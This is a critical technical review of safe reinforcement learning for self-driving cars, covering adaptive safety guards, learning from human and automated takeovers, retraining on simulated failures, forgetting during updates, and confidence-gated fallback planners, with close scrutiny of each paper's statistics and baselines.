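The score seems to have let the car drive faster, which was the purpose of the adaptive limit. During training, the car averaged 12.58 m/s with the adaptive limit, about 7% faster than with the one-second guard, and the guard intervened less than half as often.

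The adaptive limit's advantage mostly disappears after training, at least against the best fixed setting. With T fixed at seven seconds, the trained policy averaged 12.47 m/s with an intervention rate of 2.3%, compared with 12.66 m/s and 2.2% for the adaptive limit. The claim in the paper's conclusion that the method halves the intervention rate is true of the training figures but not of this comparison.

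It is also unclear whether the information in the score produced the gain. The adaptive T ranges from 0.5 to 4 seconds, so only two of the fixed settings are within its range, and those of five and seven seconds are outside it. A fairer test would fix T at the average value the network chose. An even better one would shuffle the network's values, so that the guard used the same times at the wrong moments. If the car drove just as fast with shuffled values, the score's information about the traffic would not explain the gain. The paper also doesn't report whether the fixed guards kept the importance ranking of nearby vehicles, which could account for some of the difference.

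The results for the fixed times follow no clear pattern. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute the collision rates of 2% and 3% to aggressive settings. They say a longer T means a looser limit, so seven seconds should be the most aggressive setting, yet it had no collisions in training and the most interventions. The formula might explain this, because a longer T loosens the limit at some gaps and tightens it at others. It could also be chance. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread across repeated training runs.

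In the hybrid's tests, average speed varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.82 m/s, which gives a rough idea of how much chance could matter. If speeds varied as much here, distinguishing 12.58 from 11.80 m/s would take about nine drives per method, but distinguishing 12.66 from 12.47 m/s would take about 150. Even that many drives would not show whether a second training run would produce the same ranking.

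The finished policy still depends on the guard. If the intervention rate counts steps, 2.2% means one correction every four and a half seconds on average, though the corrections probably come in clusters. Yang, Li and colleagues don't report how the finished policy drives with the guard switched off. That test would be easy to run and would show whether the policy itself had become safer or had only learned to drive fast with a guard.

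### Crossing pedestrians and weak baselines

A harder version of the scenario adds pedestrians who cross the road at random places and speeds. Here the paper compares the algorithm with a fixed guard, unguarded soft actor-critic and three methods that learn under a cost constraint. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update and aims to keep the expected cost within a limit. FOCOPS has the same aim but uses a simpler calculation. TRPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and increases the weight while the policy exceeds the limit.

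| Collision rate | Adaptive guard | Fixed guard | Soft actor-critic | FOCOPS | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0% | 0.12% | 67.8% | 51.5% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Application | 0% | 0% | 41% | 53.0% | 83% | 90% |

The guard has an advantage in the training row. It starts with a rule about safe distances and a risk network that is already trained, while the three constrained methods have to learn what is dangerous from the costs they incur. Those methods also limit only the average cost, and Yan and colleagues note that such constraints can still permit violations, especially early in training. To compare the learning methods themselves, one could put the same guard around each and measure how well each one learned.

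The application row is stranger, and the limits of an average constraint can't explain it. A method that met a budget of one collision per hundred drives would crash in about 1% of drives, which is too many for a real car but far below 90%. So either the budget was extremely loose or the policies never came close to meeting it. For example, if each collision has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, no drive can cost more than 1, so a budget of 1 or higher has no effect. Yang, Li and colleagues don't report the cost function, the budget or how they tuned these methods.

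After training, unguarded soft actor-critic crashed less often than all three cost-constrained methods, even though it has no cost constraint. CPO even crashed more often after training than during it. Soft actor-critic may have done better because it reuses old experience, whereas the constrained methods normally learn only from recent drives and so need more of them. The constrained baselines look badly set up or undertrained. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what constrained learning can achieve on this road, and they make the new algorithm look better than a strong competitor would.

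The only useful comparison left is with the fixed guard, which did almost as well as the adaptive one. The fixed guard had no collisions in application and a collision rate of 0.12% in training.

The paper gives no episode counts, but the percentages imply minimums. If the rates count episodes, a rate of 0.12% requires at least about 800 episodes, and at 800 it corresponds to a single collision. A guard with a true collision rate of 0.12% would complete 800 episodes without a collision about 38% of the time, so the adaptive guard's collision-free record could easily be luck. By the rule of three, 800 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to almost 0.4%. (For training, this rate is an average over a changing policy.) The application tests may have been much smaller. The 27.5% in the ablation requires at least 40 episodes, and 40 episodes without a collision would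 be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The difficulty of the pedestrian test is also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't give the distances at which pedestrians appeared. The guard can brake at only 2 m/s², which is ample among vehicles moving at 8 m/s or more. A car that comes up behind one of them at 12.66 m/s can match its speed in 2.3 seconds, while the gap shrinks by only about 5 m. Stopping for a pedestrian from the same speed takes 40 m. Since the guarded car hit nobody in application, pedestrians presumably seldom stepped out closer than that and stayed in its path, or the car was already driving slowly near them.

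### A real car in virtual traffic

Yang, Li and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a real car at a closed site at Tongji University with 430 m of test road. The car carried lidar, radar and cameras. A simulator ran a synchronized copy of the car and supplied virtual traffic for the algorithm to respond to. The car changed lanes and overtook, and the paper shows recordings of its steering, speed, acceleration and rate of turn.

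This set-up can reveal problems that a simulation might miss. *OVPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but much larger exercise, in which real cars from 20 teams drove through virtual traffic on a proving ground. It lists vehicle dynamics, delays in carrying out commands and unstable control among the things simulators tend to get wrong. A test with a real car could show, for instance, that the steering responds too slowly for the lane changes the policy plans.

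The test is much less informative about other road users. No real driver reacts to the car's manoeuvres, and the simulator presumably gives the algorithm the exact position of every virtual vehicle, so the test leaves out errors in sensing other vehicles.

The test was also small. At 12 m/s, the car covers 430 m in 36 seconds. Yang, Li and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, how often a human took over, or whether the policy learned anything on the track. With 95% confidence, a single run without a crash rules out only crash rates above 95%. The authors call the test a preliminary verification, which seems right. It shows that the software can control a real car through an overtaking manoeuvre.

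Zhang and colleagues describe a more demanding test of this type. Each car in their dataset drove for about ten minutes through a chain of 15 scenarios. In one, a pedestrian steps out from a spot with poor visibility; in another, an ambulance runs a red light. The organisers scored every scenario separately for safety, efficiency, comfort, rule compliance and effect on other traffic, so a good average is less likely to hide a weakness in one situation. The imitation-based method from August 2024 was also tested on a sequence of scenarios, though a shorter one, on the same 430 m of road. Its car avoided an obstacle jutting into the lane, a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in, but that paper doesn't say how many times the researchers repeated the sequence.

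### Later work

The group has since built a tool that could test the guard much harder. In *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated vehicle to disrupt the car under test. They saved versions of this attacker as its aggression varied during training, then used them to train a network whose aggression an engineer can set from 0 to 1. At 0.2, the attacker barely affects the car behind it. At 0.5, it cuts in, then brakes and accelerates sharply. At 0.8, it keeps harassing the car until they collide.

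The car in those experiments used another of the group's learned policies, not the guarded one from 2024. An attacker like this would be a good test of the 2024 guard, whose formula assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. A sufficiently aggressive attacker can hit any car, so a collision alone would prove little. It would be more informative to test whether the adaptive guard still prevents collisions at a higher attacker setting than a fixed guard does.

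Other follow-up work has moved away from the risk score. *Continual Adaptation for Autonomous Driving with the Mixture of Progressive Experts Network* (2025), also from members of the group, is about adapting to new conditions over time. Yan and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the 2023 framework, use a safe distance calculated from reaction time and maximum braking. They train up to 11 networks, each with a different set of permitted actions. If the first network proposes an unsafe action, a network without that action proposes the next one. Each network learns from the actions it carried out, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 algorithm's training records. One weakness of the design is that its table of safe actions always contains at least one entry, so it lists holding the current speed as safe even when the gaps to all four surrounding vehicles are too short.

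No other group appears to have repeated the 2024 experiments. The guard as printed seems to contain errors, and the baselines' settings are missing, so a team that got different results could not tell whether the method had failed or their implementation differed from the original.

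## Experiments on learning from takeovers and failures

The Tongji guard replaces dangerous actions but gives the policy no example of good driving to learn from. Other systems use a risk estimate to hand control to a better driver, then train the policy on what that driver did. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* describes one such system, SAGE (self-aware guided exploration). Its self-awareness consists of two scores, called fear and curiosity. Fear estimates how dangerous and uncertain the next few moments are, and curiosity measures how badly the system predicted the previous moment.

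### The takeover threshold

Both scores come from a world model, a group of neural networks that predict what will happen if the car takes a given action. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and for the safety cost. SAGE averages the means to get a predicted state $\hat s_{t+1}$ and a predicted cost $\hat c_t$, which in practice is the probability of a safety violation. It averages the standard deviations to get an uncertainty $\hat\sigma_t$, rescaled to a similar range. The fear score is a weighted sum of cost and uncertainty, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

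$$F_t = \beta\,\hat c_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma_t$$

The world model can also simulate several steps ahead, so the score can rise before a violation is imminent. The curiosity score is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state, and a high value lowers the threshold τ for a takeover:

$$C_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert_2, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

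The function ρ rescales the curiosity score using a running average of its recent values. When $F_t$ exceeds $\tau_t$, an expert takes over and keeps control for a short time to prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

In a made-up example, β is 0.5 and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. A truck drifts towards the car's lane, and the world model predicts a violation with probability 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which gives a fear score of 0.4. On a familiar road, ρ might be 0.25. The threshold is then 0.6 − 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5, so the policy keeps driving. On a road where recent predictions have been poor, ρ might be 0.75. The threshold is then 0.3, so the expert takes over at the same fear score.

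Curiosity lowers the threshold only after the world model has made a wrong prediction. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, the fear score has to trigger the takeover by itself until that error occurs.

The uncertainty term may not be able to do that. SAGE uses $\hat\sigma_t$ as a sign of how unfamiliar a situation is, but $\hat\sigma_t$ is the average of the networks' predicted standard deviations, which does not measure whether the networks disagree. Suppose five networks predict that the gap to the next car will be 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The five predictions have a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, but $\hat\sigma_t$ is 0.5 metres, the same as if all five networks had predicted 14.

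Disagreement between the networks is the more useful signal, because networks trained on the same data tend to agree where data is plentiful and diverge where it is scarce. Each network's own spread may also grow in unfamiliar traffic, but the training does not ensure this, so the fear score could stay low when an expert is needed. Adding the variance of the means would require little extra computation, since SAGE already computes the means.

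### What the policy learns from the expert

After a takeover, SAGE trains the policy to imitate the expert's actions, but it does not give them all the same weight. The weight is

$$\omega = \exp\!\big(Q(s,a^{\text{expert}}) - Q(s,a^{\text{policy}})\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert's action is worth one point more than the policy's, the weight is 2.7. If it is worth one point less, the weight is 0.37. The formula has no upper limit, so a five-point advantage gives a weight of 148, and the results probably depend a good deal on the scale of the rewards.

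A bigger worry is that the critic is least reliable during takeovers, because they happen in unfamiliar states for which it has little data. If it overestimates the value of the policy's mistaken action, the weight falls and the policy learns little from the correction.

SAGE also uses the fear score in ordinary reinforcement learning. It maximises the return subject to $\mathbb{E}[F_t] \le F_0$, raising a penalty weight λ while average fear is above the limit $F_0$ and lowering it otherwise. Because the constraint is on an average, it can still permit a few seconds of extreme danger. The constraint also applies to predicted danger, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the world model.

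A separate penalty for safety violations is supposed to give every drive that ends in a violation a lower value than any safe drive, so it has to outweigh the best rewards the car could collect before the crash. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash that becomes inevitable ten steps before it happens, the paper's formula gives a penalty of about 10.6 + 1.1λ. But the derivation subtracts the fear term once per drive, whereas the value function subtracts it at every step. A safe drive with a persistently high fear score could therefore have a lower value than one that ends in a crash. The paper presents SAGE as a way to reduce risk, with no guarantee of absolute safety.

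### Four tests of SAGE

In the first test, a policy controlled a simulated car's acceleration on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then on a different route for 500. The second route also had unfamiliar vehicles, such as buses and fire engines. After the switch, success rates fell for soft actor-critic and for FNI-RL, an earlier method with a similar fear signal. SAGE's success rate fell less and recovered faster. However, its expert on the second route was a policy that had already trained there. The test therefore shows that SAGE can learn a route from an expert that already knows it, which is easier than adapting to a route that no available expert has learned. The success rates were also measured during training, when the expert could still step in, so the expert's driving may partly explain the smaller drop.

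The second test has the strongest numbers. It used 500 traffic scenarios from Waymo's recordings, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. An adversarial version changed the paths of other vehicles to make dangerous events, such as sudden cut-ins, more likely. These are the test results, averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | Collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions in adversarial traffic | Success in adversarial traffic |
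|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3 (a similar actor-critic method) | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE had fewer than half as many collisions as the next-best method in adversarial traffic. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a single pass through 100 scenarios. Slow driving doesn't explain it either, since SAGE averaged 7.9 m/s, compared with 8.1 for FNI-RL and 8.4 for soft actor-critic.

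It is harder to tell which part of SAGE produced the gain. The expert was another policy trained by standard reinforcement learning, and the paper does not report how often it crashed. If it was much better than the soft actor-critic baseline, SAGE may have gained mostly by copying a good driver, which the other methods in the table did not have. The experiments also do not include a version with a fixed threshold or with takeovers at random moments, so they do not show how much the fear and curiosity scores contributed.

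In the third test, in CARLA, a pedestrian emerged from in front of a parked truck that had hidden them from the car. The expert in this test had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. A baseline without an expert still collided after long training, while SAGE's time to collision gradually increased. Both methods trained on the same scenario used to evaluate them.

The field test used a small ground robot moving indoors at about 0.4 m/s. It drove through a narrow gap, around a barrier and past a moving obstacle in two encounters. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials. HG-DAgger, the most informative comparison because it also learns from expert interventions, reached it in 70. If the two were equally reliable, all ten failures would be HG-DAgger's by chance in only about one in 1,400 such comparisons. By the rule of three, 80 successes are still consistent with a failure rate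 of nearly 4%. The result is also weak evidence about cars, because a robot moving this slowly can stop almost at once.

### Working out what a takeover was about

In SAGE, a computed score determines when the expert steps in. On a real road, a human driver usually makes that decision, and may react late or take over for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) explains why directly imitating recordings of these takeovers can be harmful. A six-second recording that starts before a takeover contains the policy's mistake and then the human's late correction, so a policy trained to reproduce the whole recording learns to do both.

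*DRARL* (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the moment when the problem behind a disengagement, or takeover by the driver, began. The method assumes that a policy fails when another road user does something that was rare in the policy's training.

To find that moment, the researchers train a prediction network on the policy's past driving. At each half-second frame before the takeover, the network generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second later. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01% under the distribution of these predictions, the method marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It treats the first such moment as the start of the reason for the takeover. If it finds no unfamiliar behaviour, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

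The policy then trains in a simulation built around the reason for the takeover or failure. Suppose a cyclist who would normally have yielded sped up instead. In some episodes, the simulated cyclist speeds up as recorded and only then starts reacting to the car, which teaches the policy to handle the danger. In others, the cyclist starts reacting earlier and probably doesn't speed up, which should keep the policy from learning to brake for every cyclist.

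Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt two dangerous types in CARLA, with 100 cases of each. They trained on less than 5% of the cases and tested on all of them, including milder versions meant to expose overcautious driving. One baseline trained on exact replays of the recordings. Another used the same simulation method but chose the starting moment at random.

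| Training method | Pedestrian or cyclist rushes across: collided / got stuck / passed | Overtaking car cuts in: collided / got stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

Collision rates alone can be misleading. With pedestrians and cyclists, the random baseline avoided most collisions largely by getting stuck. A comparison of starting points also supports the main idea. When training started at the moment of the takeover, the policy barely improved, presumably because it was too late to avoid the danger. Starting as early as possible did not give the best results either.

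The evidence for the detector itself is weaker. It correctly found no reason in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving, used as a proxy for casual takeovers, and in 94.7% of 600 frames where the policy was not at fault. Counting only road users within 20 metres raised the first figure to 99.7%. But a detector that never found a reason would score 100% on both tests. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the detector finds the right reason when there is one, though the driving results suggest that it often does.

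The real takeovers also came from robotaxis, but the improved policy was a different one, trained in CARLA. The method found behaviour that was unfamiliar to the simulated policy, which may not be what led to the robotaxi takeovers. It also cannot find mistakes in ordinary traffic. If a policy misjudges a lane change it has trained on thousands of times, the method detects nothing unfamiliar and discards the takeover as casual.

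An automated expert makes the timing of takeovers more consistent. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) ran a rule-based driver alongside a camera-based policy in CARLA. The rule-based driver took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The policy first imitated these corrections, then trained on pairs of actions to prefer the expert's action over its own.

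Four rounds raised the share of test routes completed on time without a violation from 25% to 41%, and further rounds added little improvement. In a one-round comparison, imitation alone reached 30%, preference training alone 33% and the combination 35%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but does not suppress bad ones enough. Their expert read the exact positions of all road users from the simulator and still completed only 83% of the routes. No such expert exists on a real road, where it would have to rely on the same imperfect sensors as the policy.

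### Learning from simulated failures

A policy can also learn from failures without an expert driver, if a computer can work out afterwards what the policy should have done. *Learning from Mistakes* does this on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs. Its planner chooses among 4,096 paths. The method runs the planner in simulation and marks the four seconds before each collision or road departure. It also marks near misses and clear disagreements with the human driver in the log.

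For each marked moment, the method restores the scene and scores up to 1,024 alternative paths for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the road and route. It drops moments with no feasible path because they would not help train the planner. When the car is close to where the human was, the target depends mostly on the human's actions. Farther away, the human's path may no longer be possible, so the target depends on the rules instead. *RefineDrive* (2026) likewise starts from collisions and road departures in a policy's own simulated drives, then corrects them through supervised training and reinforcement learning.

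The retraining mixes new corrections with up to 4,096 stored ones and some original human driving. This technique, called replay, is meant to prevent the planner from losing old corrections as it learns new ones. Five rounds on a set of 272 hard scenarios gave the following scores out of 100, where round 0 is the same planner for every method:

| Training method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
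|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings of the same scenarios | 60.7 | 60.8 | – | – |
| Human-guided corrections, no replay | 60.7 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| Scored corrections, no replay | 60.7 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Full method | 60.7 | 71.6 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

The best rival planner in the comparison scored 79.4, but the method was trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, an advantage the rivals presumably did not have. Training on human recordings of those scenarios hardly helped, so exposure to them alone does not explain the gain. The planner could still have memorised the corrections for each scene. Its score also rose from 65.3 to 78.4 when the other vehicles reacted to the car instead of replaying recordings, which suggests that it learned more than one fixed sequence of moves, though the 272 scenes were the same. The results show that the method can repair known failures, but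 showing that it prevents new ones would require a test on unseen scenarios.

The first round also made the planner much more cautious. Its collision score (higher is safer) rose from 75.6 to 91.4, while its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. Later rounds restored most of the lost progress. Between the third and fifth rounds, the overall score kept rising but the collision score fell from 94.9 to 93.2, so a developer who watched only the overall score would have missed a small loss of safety.

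### Whether fixing one failure creates others

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The drop from 79.5 to 76.2 without replay fits this pattern, though the paper gives only one score per round and no repeated runs. *MindDrive* (2025) reports a larger drop, which it attributes to forgetting. Its driving model's success rate peaked at 55% after two rounds of online reinforcement learning and fell to 45% with more training. An overall score can't show whether the policy lost old skills or got worse in some other way.

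That requires following individual scenarios, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) did in *ContinualDrive*. They updated each of two trained planners on seven groups of nuPlan scenarios, one group after another. They then counted how many of 56 test scenarios the updated planner newly failed or newly passed, compared with the original. Full retraining changes every weight in the network. An adapter is a small set of added weights that is trained while the rest stay fixed.

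| Planner | Update method | Newly failed | Newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (passed 32 of 56 before) | Full retraining | 19 | 4 |
| | Adapter | 12 | 4 |
| | Adapter with replay | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner (passed 48 of 56 before) | Full retraining | 14 | 3 |
| | Adapter | 28 | 2 |
| | Adapter with replay | 1 | 2 |

In these runs, updating the planner usually caused more failures than it fixed. Across the 24 main runs, no update method measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving. The researchers re-tested the final planners from eight runs on a larger set of 630 scenarios, and all eight scored below the original, including the two that used replay. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but did not beat the original score, so forgetting alone cannot explain the results.

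Many individual scenarios also changed outcome even when the average pass rate changed little. In the main PlanTF runs, an update changed the outcome of 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside its training group on average, while the net pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of this is noise, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Still, a steady average doesn't help passengers in scenarios that the policy used to pass and now fails.

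The order of updates also mattered. Training the Diffusion Planner's adapter on a group labelled "stationary" made the planner drive much worse outside that group. The damage remained in the final version when that group came last, but later updates largely repaired it when the group came earlier. The final version then looked fine, although vehicles in a real fleet might have driven with the damaged version in the meantime.

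Six of the 12 PlanTF runs would have passed as improvements under a test that takes less computation, which measures how closely the planned path matches the human's recorded path. All six scored worse than the original when the planner drove the simulated car.

Li and colleagues trained on ordinary human driving, so their results apply to routine retraining rather than to repairing specific failures. Targeted corrections might do less damage, or more if they change the policy sharply in a few rare situations. Replay helped in both settings, but it protects only what the developer has stored. In *ContinualDrive*, the memory held no data from the planner's original training.

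Another approach is to keep old skills where new training cannot overwrite them. *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) stores separate driving skills as models in the cloud and trains a higher-level policy to combine them. In simulated car-following, this method had 34% fewer potentially hazardous events than a standard reinforcement-learning baseline. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) presents a method with a similar aim for driving models that process language. The method selects among specialised modules according to the scene and the prompt.

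The experiments on takeovers provide little evidence about forgetting. DRARL's tests cover the two types of danger it trained on and milder versions of them. SAGE's policy learned a second route, but the paper does not report how it then drove on the first.

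## Vehicle trials of learned policies with a conventional fallback

A fallback gate needs only a conventional planner as its baseline policy, whereas learning from takeovers requires an expert who drives better than the learned policy. In each situation, the gate estimates the return from the learned policy's action and from the baseline's. It lets the learned policy drive only when confidence that its action is better is high enough. The baseline drives in all other situations, including those with too little data for a reliable estimate.

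The Tongji guard checks actions against a safe-distance rule. A fallback gate has no such rule and accepts a risky action if the expected return is high enough, so its protection depends on the reward, the baseline and the confidence estimate.

### Confidence from repeated experience

A group at Tsinghua University has worked on this idea since at least 2021. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to be having difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone.

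The confidence estimate used the Lindeberg–Lévy central limit theorem. The average of $n$ independent returns, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If 16 recorded attempts have an average return of 0.8 and a σ of 0.4, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1, and the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true mean is about 0.64. With 400 attempts and the same average and σ, the bound is about 0.77. A policy can therefore gain control as more attempts are recorded, even if its average return stays the same.

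This method works badly for rare crashes. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and all 16 attempts succeed, the measured σ is zero and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even though 16 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of 17%. The method also needs repeated attempts in much the same situation, which a car seldom gets in unusual traffic.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a 2022 follow-up on "trustworthy" improvement used the same theorem. Their own method, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), replaces the theorem with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that can apply experience from one situation to similar ones.

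### How ten networks vote

The baseline planner in UBRL generates seven smooth six-second paths. It discards those it predicts will end in a collision and picks the best of the rest based on comfort, speed and closeness to the route. If no path is left, it brakes. The learned policy chooses from the same seven paths and the braking manoeuvre, but it can pick a path that the baseline has discarded.

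Ten value networks estimate how good each choice is. They start from different random weights and train on overlapping but different samples of the same driving, because each recorded step has an 80% chance of entering any one network's training data. Disagreement between the networks can therefore indicate that data is scarce, which SAGE's fear score does not do.

For every available action, the gate counts the networks that rate it above the baseline's action. The action with the most votes becomes the learned policy's proposal. With $Q_n(s,a)$ for network $n$'s estimate of the return from action $a$ in state $s$, the vote share is

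$$P(s) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[\,Q_n(s,a_{\text{learned}}) > Q_n(s,a_{\text{baseline}})\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The proposal goes ahead only if this share exceeds a threshold, the ten networks' average estimate for it is at least as high as for the baseline's action, and both actions have come up often enough in training in similar states.

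For example, a car is waiting to turn left. The baseline would keep waiting, but the learned policy proposes to take a gap. All ten networks value waiting at 0.70. Eight value the turn at 0.85, and two value it at 0.50 because they predict that an oncoming car will arrive sooner. The vote share for turning is 0.8, and the average value of turning is 0.78. The car turns if the vote threshold is 0.7 and there has been enough training in similar states.

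A more cautious rule would give the two dissenting networks more weight. In *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) train an ensemble of models to predict how other traffic will move, then judge each candidate policy by its lowest estimated return across the ensemble. In this example, the lowest estimates are 0.50 for turning and 0.70 for waiting, so under their rule the car would wait.

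A vote share of 0.8 also doesn't mean an 80% chance that the turn is better. If the two actions were equally good and each network voted by an independent coin toss, eight or more votes would occur about 5% of the time. But the gate picks the most popular of seven alternatives to the baseline's action. If all seven were only as good as the baseline's action and their votes were independent, at least one would get eight or more votes about a third of the time. The check on average value removes some of these chance results. Real votes are not independent, because the networks share most of their data.

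### The left-turn experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested UBRL in CARLA at a T-junction without traffic lights, where the car had to turn left through traffic from both directions. The other drivers reacted to the car in randomly varied ways. The researchers saved versions of the policy throughout about 300,000 training steps and gave the car 1,000 attempts in each test.

UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training, and it beat the baseline at every stage tested. A learned policy without the gate performed worse than the baseline until about 120,000 steps. The gate made a partly trained policy usable at this junction, and the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

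In the fully trained system, vote thresholds below 0.4 made little difference, and higher ones lowered the success rate by rejecting good actions. Adding a minimum training count improved performance, though a minimum above about 80 could reduce performance again.

The success rate is a poor measure of safety because a collision and a five-second stop both count as failures. At 94.8%, the car failed in 52 of 1,000 attempts, and the paper does not report how many were collisions. If the baseline failed mostly by waiting too long, UBRL could have raised both the success rate and the number of collisions.

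The reward has the same problem. It is 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either a collision or getting stuck. The only other influence on the return is the discount factor of 0.995 per step. At the stated planning rate of ten steps per second, a success five seconds later is worth $0.995^{50}$, or 0.78, of a success now. Even a gate that estimates the return correctly can therefore increase the number of crashes, because it would choose an immediate turn with a 20% chance of a crash, worth 0.80, over a five-second wait followed by a certain success. The training records contain only about ten steps per attempt, so the learning steps may have been longer and this effect smaller.

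### DCARL and the Winter Olympics

The group's most prominent result is dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning (DCARL), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe it as a technology for "guaranteed continuous improvement", meaning that more training never makes performance worse. The car learns from data it collects while driving and does not need a long training phase beforehand. In simulation and on an experimental vehicle, they found that DCARL matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage.

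The group also demonstrated DCARL on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* quotes team member Cao Zhong as saying that performance kept improving as mileage and data increased. The team leader, Yang Diange, said large-scale tests on open roads were still to come. According to Tsinghua University's *冬奥延庆世葡园站第36棒火炬手杨殿阁教授*, a profile of Yang as a torchbearer, he also helped run the city's wider programme of self-driving demonstrations at the Games, in a project that included Baidu and the vehicle maker Foton. Some of the self-driving vehicles at the Games may therefore not have used DCARL.

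The group's summary and the Xinhua report don't give distances or the number of cases or takeovers. They also don't give the share of the driving that the learned policy did, which matters most for a fallback gate. If the gate never selected the learned policy, the car would match the default policy at every stage and could complete a flawless demonstration without testing the learned policy.

### A fallback that was itself learned

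*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of gate, but its fallback is a neural network trained by a human supervisor. In the first of the method's two stages, the supervisor watches the car drive and takes over when necessary. Training gives the supervisor's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced −1, then spreads these values to the states leading up to the takeover. This produces a human-guided policy. In the second stage of the method, called C-HAC, a copy of that policy learns from an ordinary driving reward, and the gate chooses between the copy and the original.

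C-HAC does not use a vote. One network predicts a mean return $Q$ and a standard deviation σ for each policy's action, and the gate calculates

$$P(\text{self-learning is better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{self}}-Q_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{self}}^2+\sigma_{\text{human}}^2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution. The self-learning policy drives if the result exceeds 85%. If the predicted returns are 12 and 10 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 92% and the self-learning policy drives. If both standard deviations are 1.5, the probability is 83% and the human-guided policy keeps control.

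The weak point is σ. Like SAGE's uncertainty term, it measures how much returns vary between drives, not how uncertain the network's estimate of their average is. The gate may therefore reject a policy that is reliably better on average in busy traffic, where returns vary widely however much data there is. It may also accept an untested policy on an unfamiliar road.

In the MetaDrive simulator, C-HAC's human-guided policy reached its destination in 83% of test drives and had 0.31 collisions per drive. After self-learning, these figures were 91% and 0.16. The human demonstrations had a 97% success rate and 0.39 collisions per drive, so the final policy crashed less often than the human drivers but reached its destination less often.

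Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The percentages are the fall in test performance during the self-learning stage:

| Version | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20% |
| Gate compares mean returns only, with no confidence margin | 50% |
| No shared control: the self-learning policy always drives | 70% |

The gate clearly limited the damage from self-learning, in large part because of the confidence margin. But even the full method lost a fifth of its performance before it recovered and improved. Unless those tests ran the self-learning policy without its gate, the system performed well below the fallback for a while, although the fallback was supposed to set its minimum performance.

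Exploration also remained dangerous. The self-learning stage had about 140 collisions in 950,000 steps, compared with about 7,400 in a million steps for the same type of learning algorithm without human guidance or a gate. At ten steps per second, the rate C-HAC used in its road test, the self-learning stage would have had about one collision every 11 minutes.

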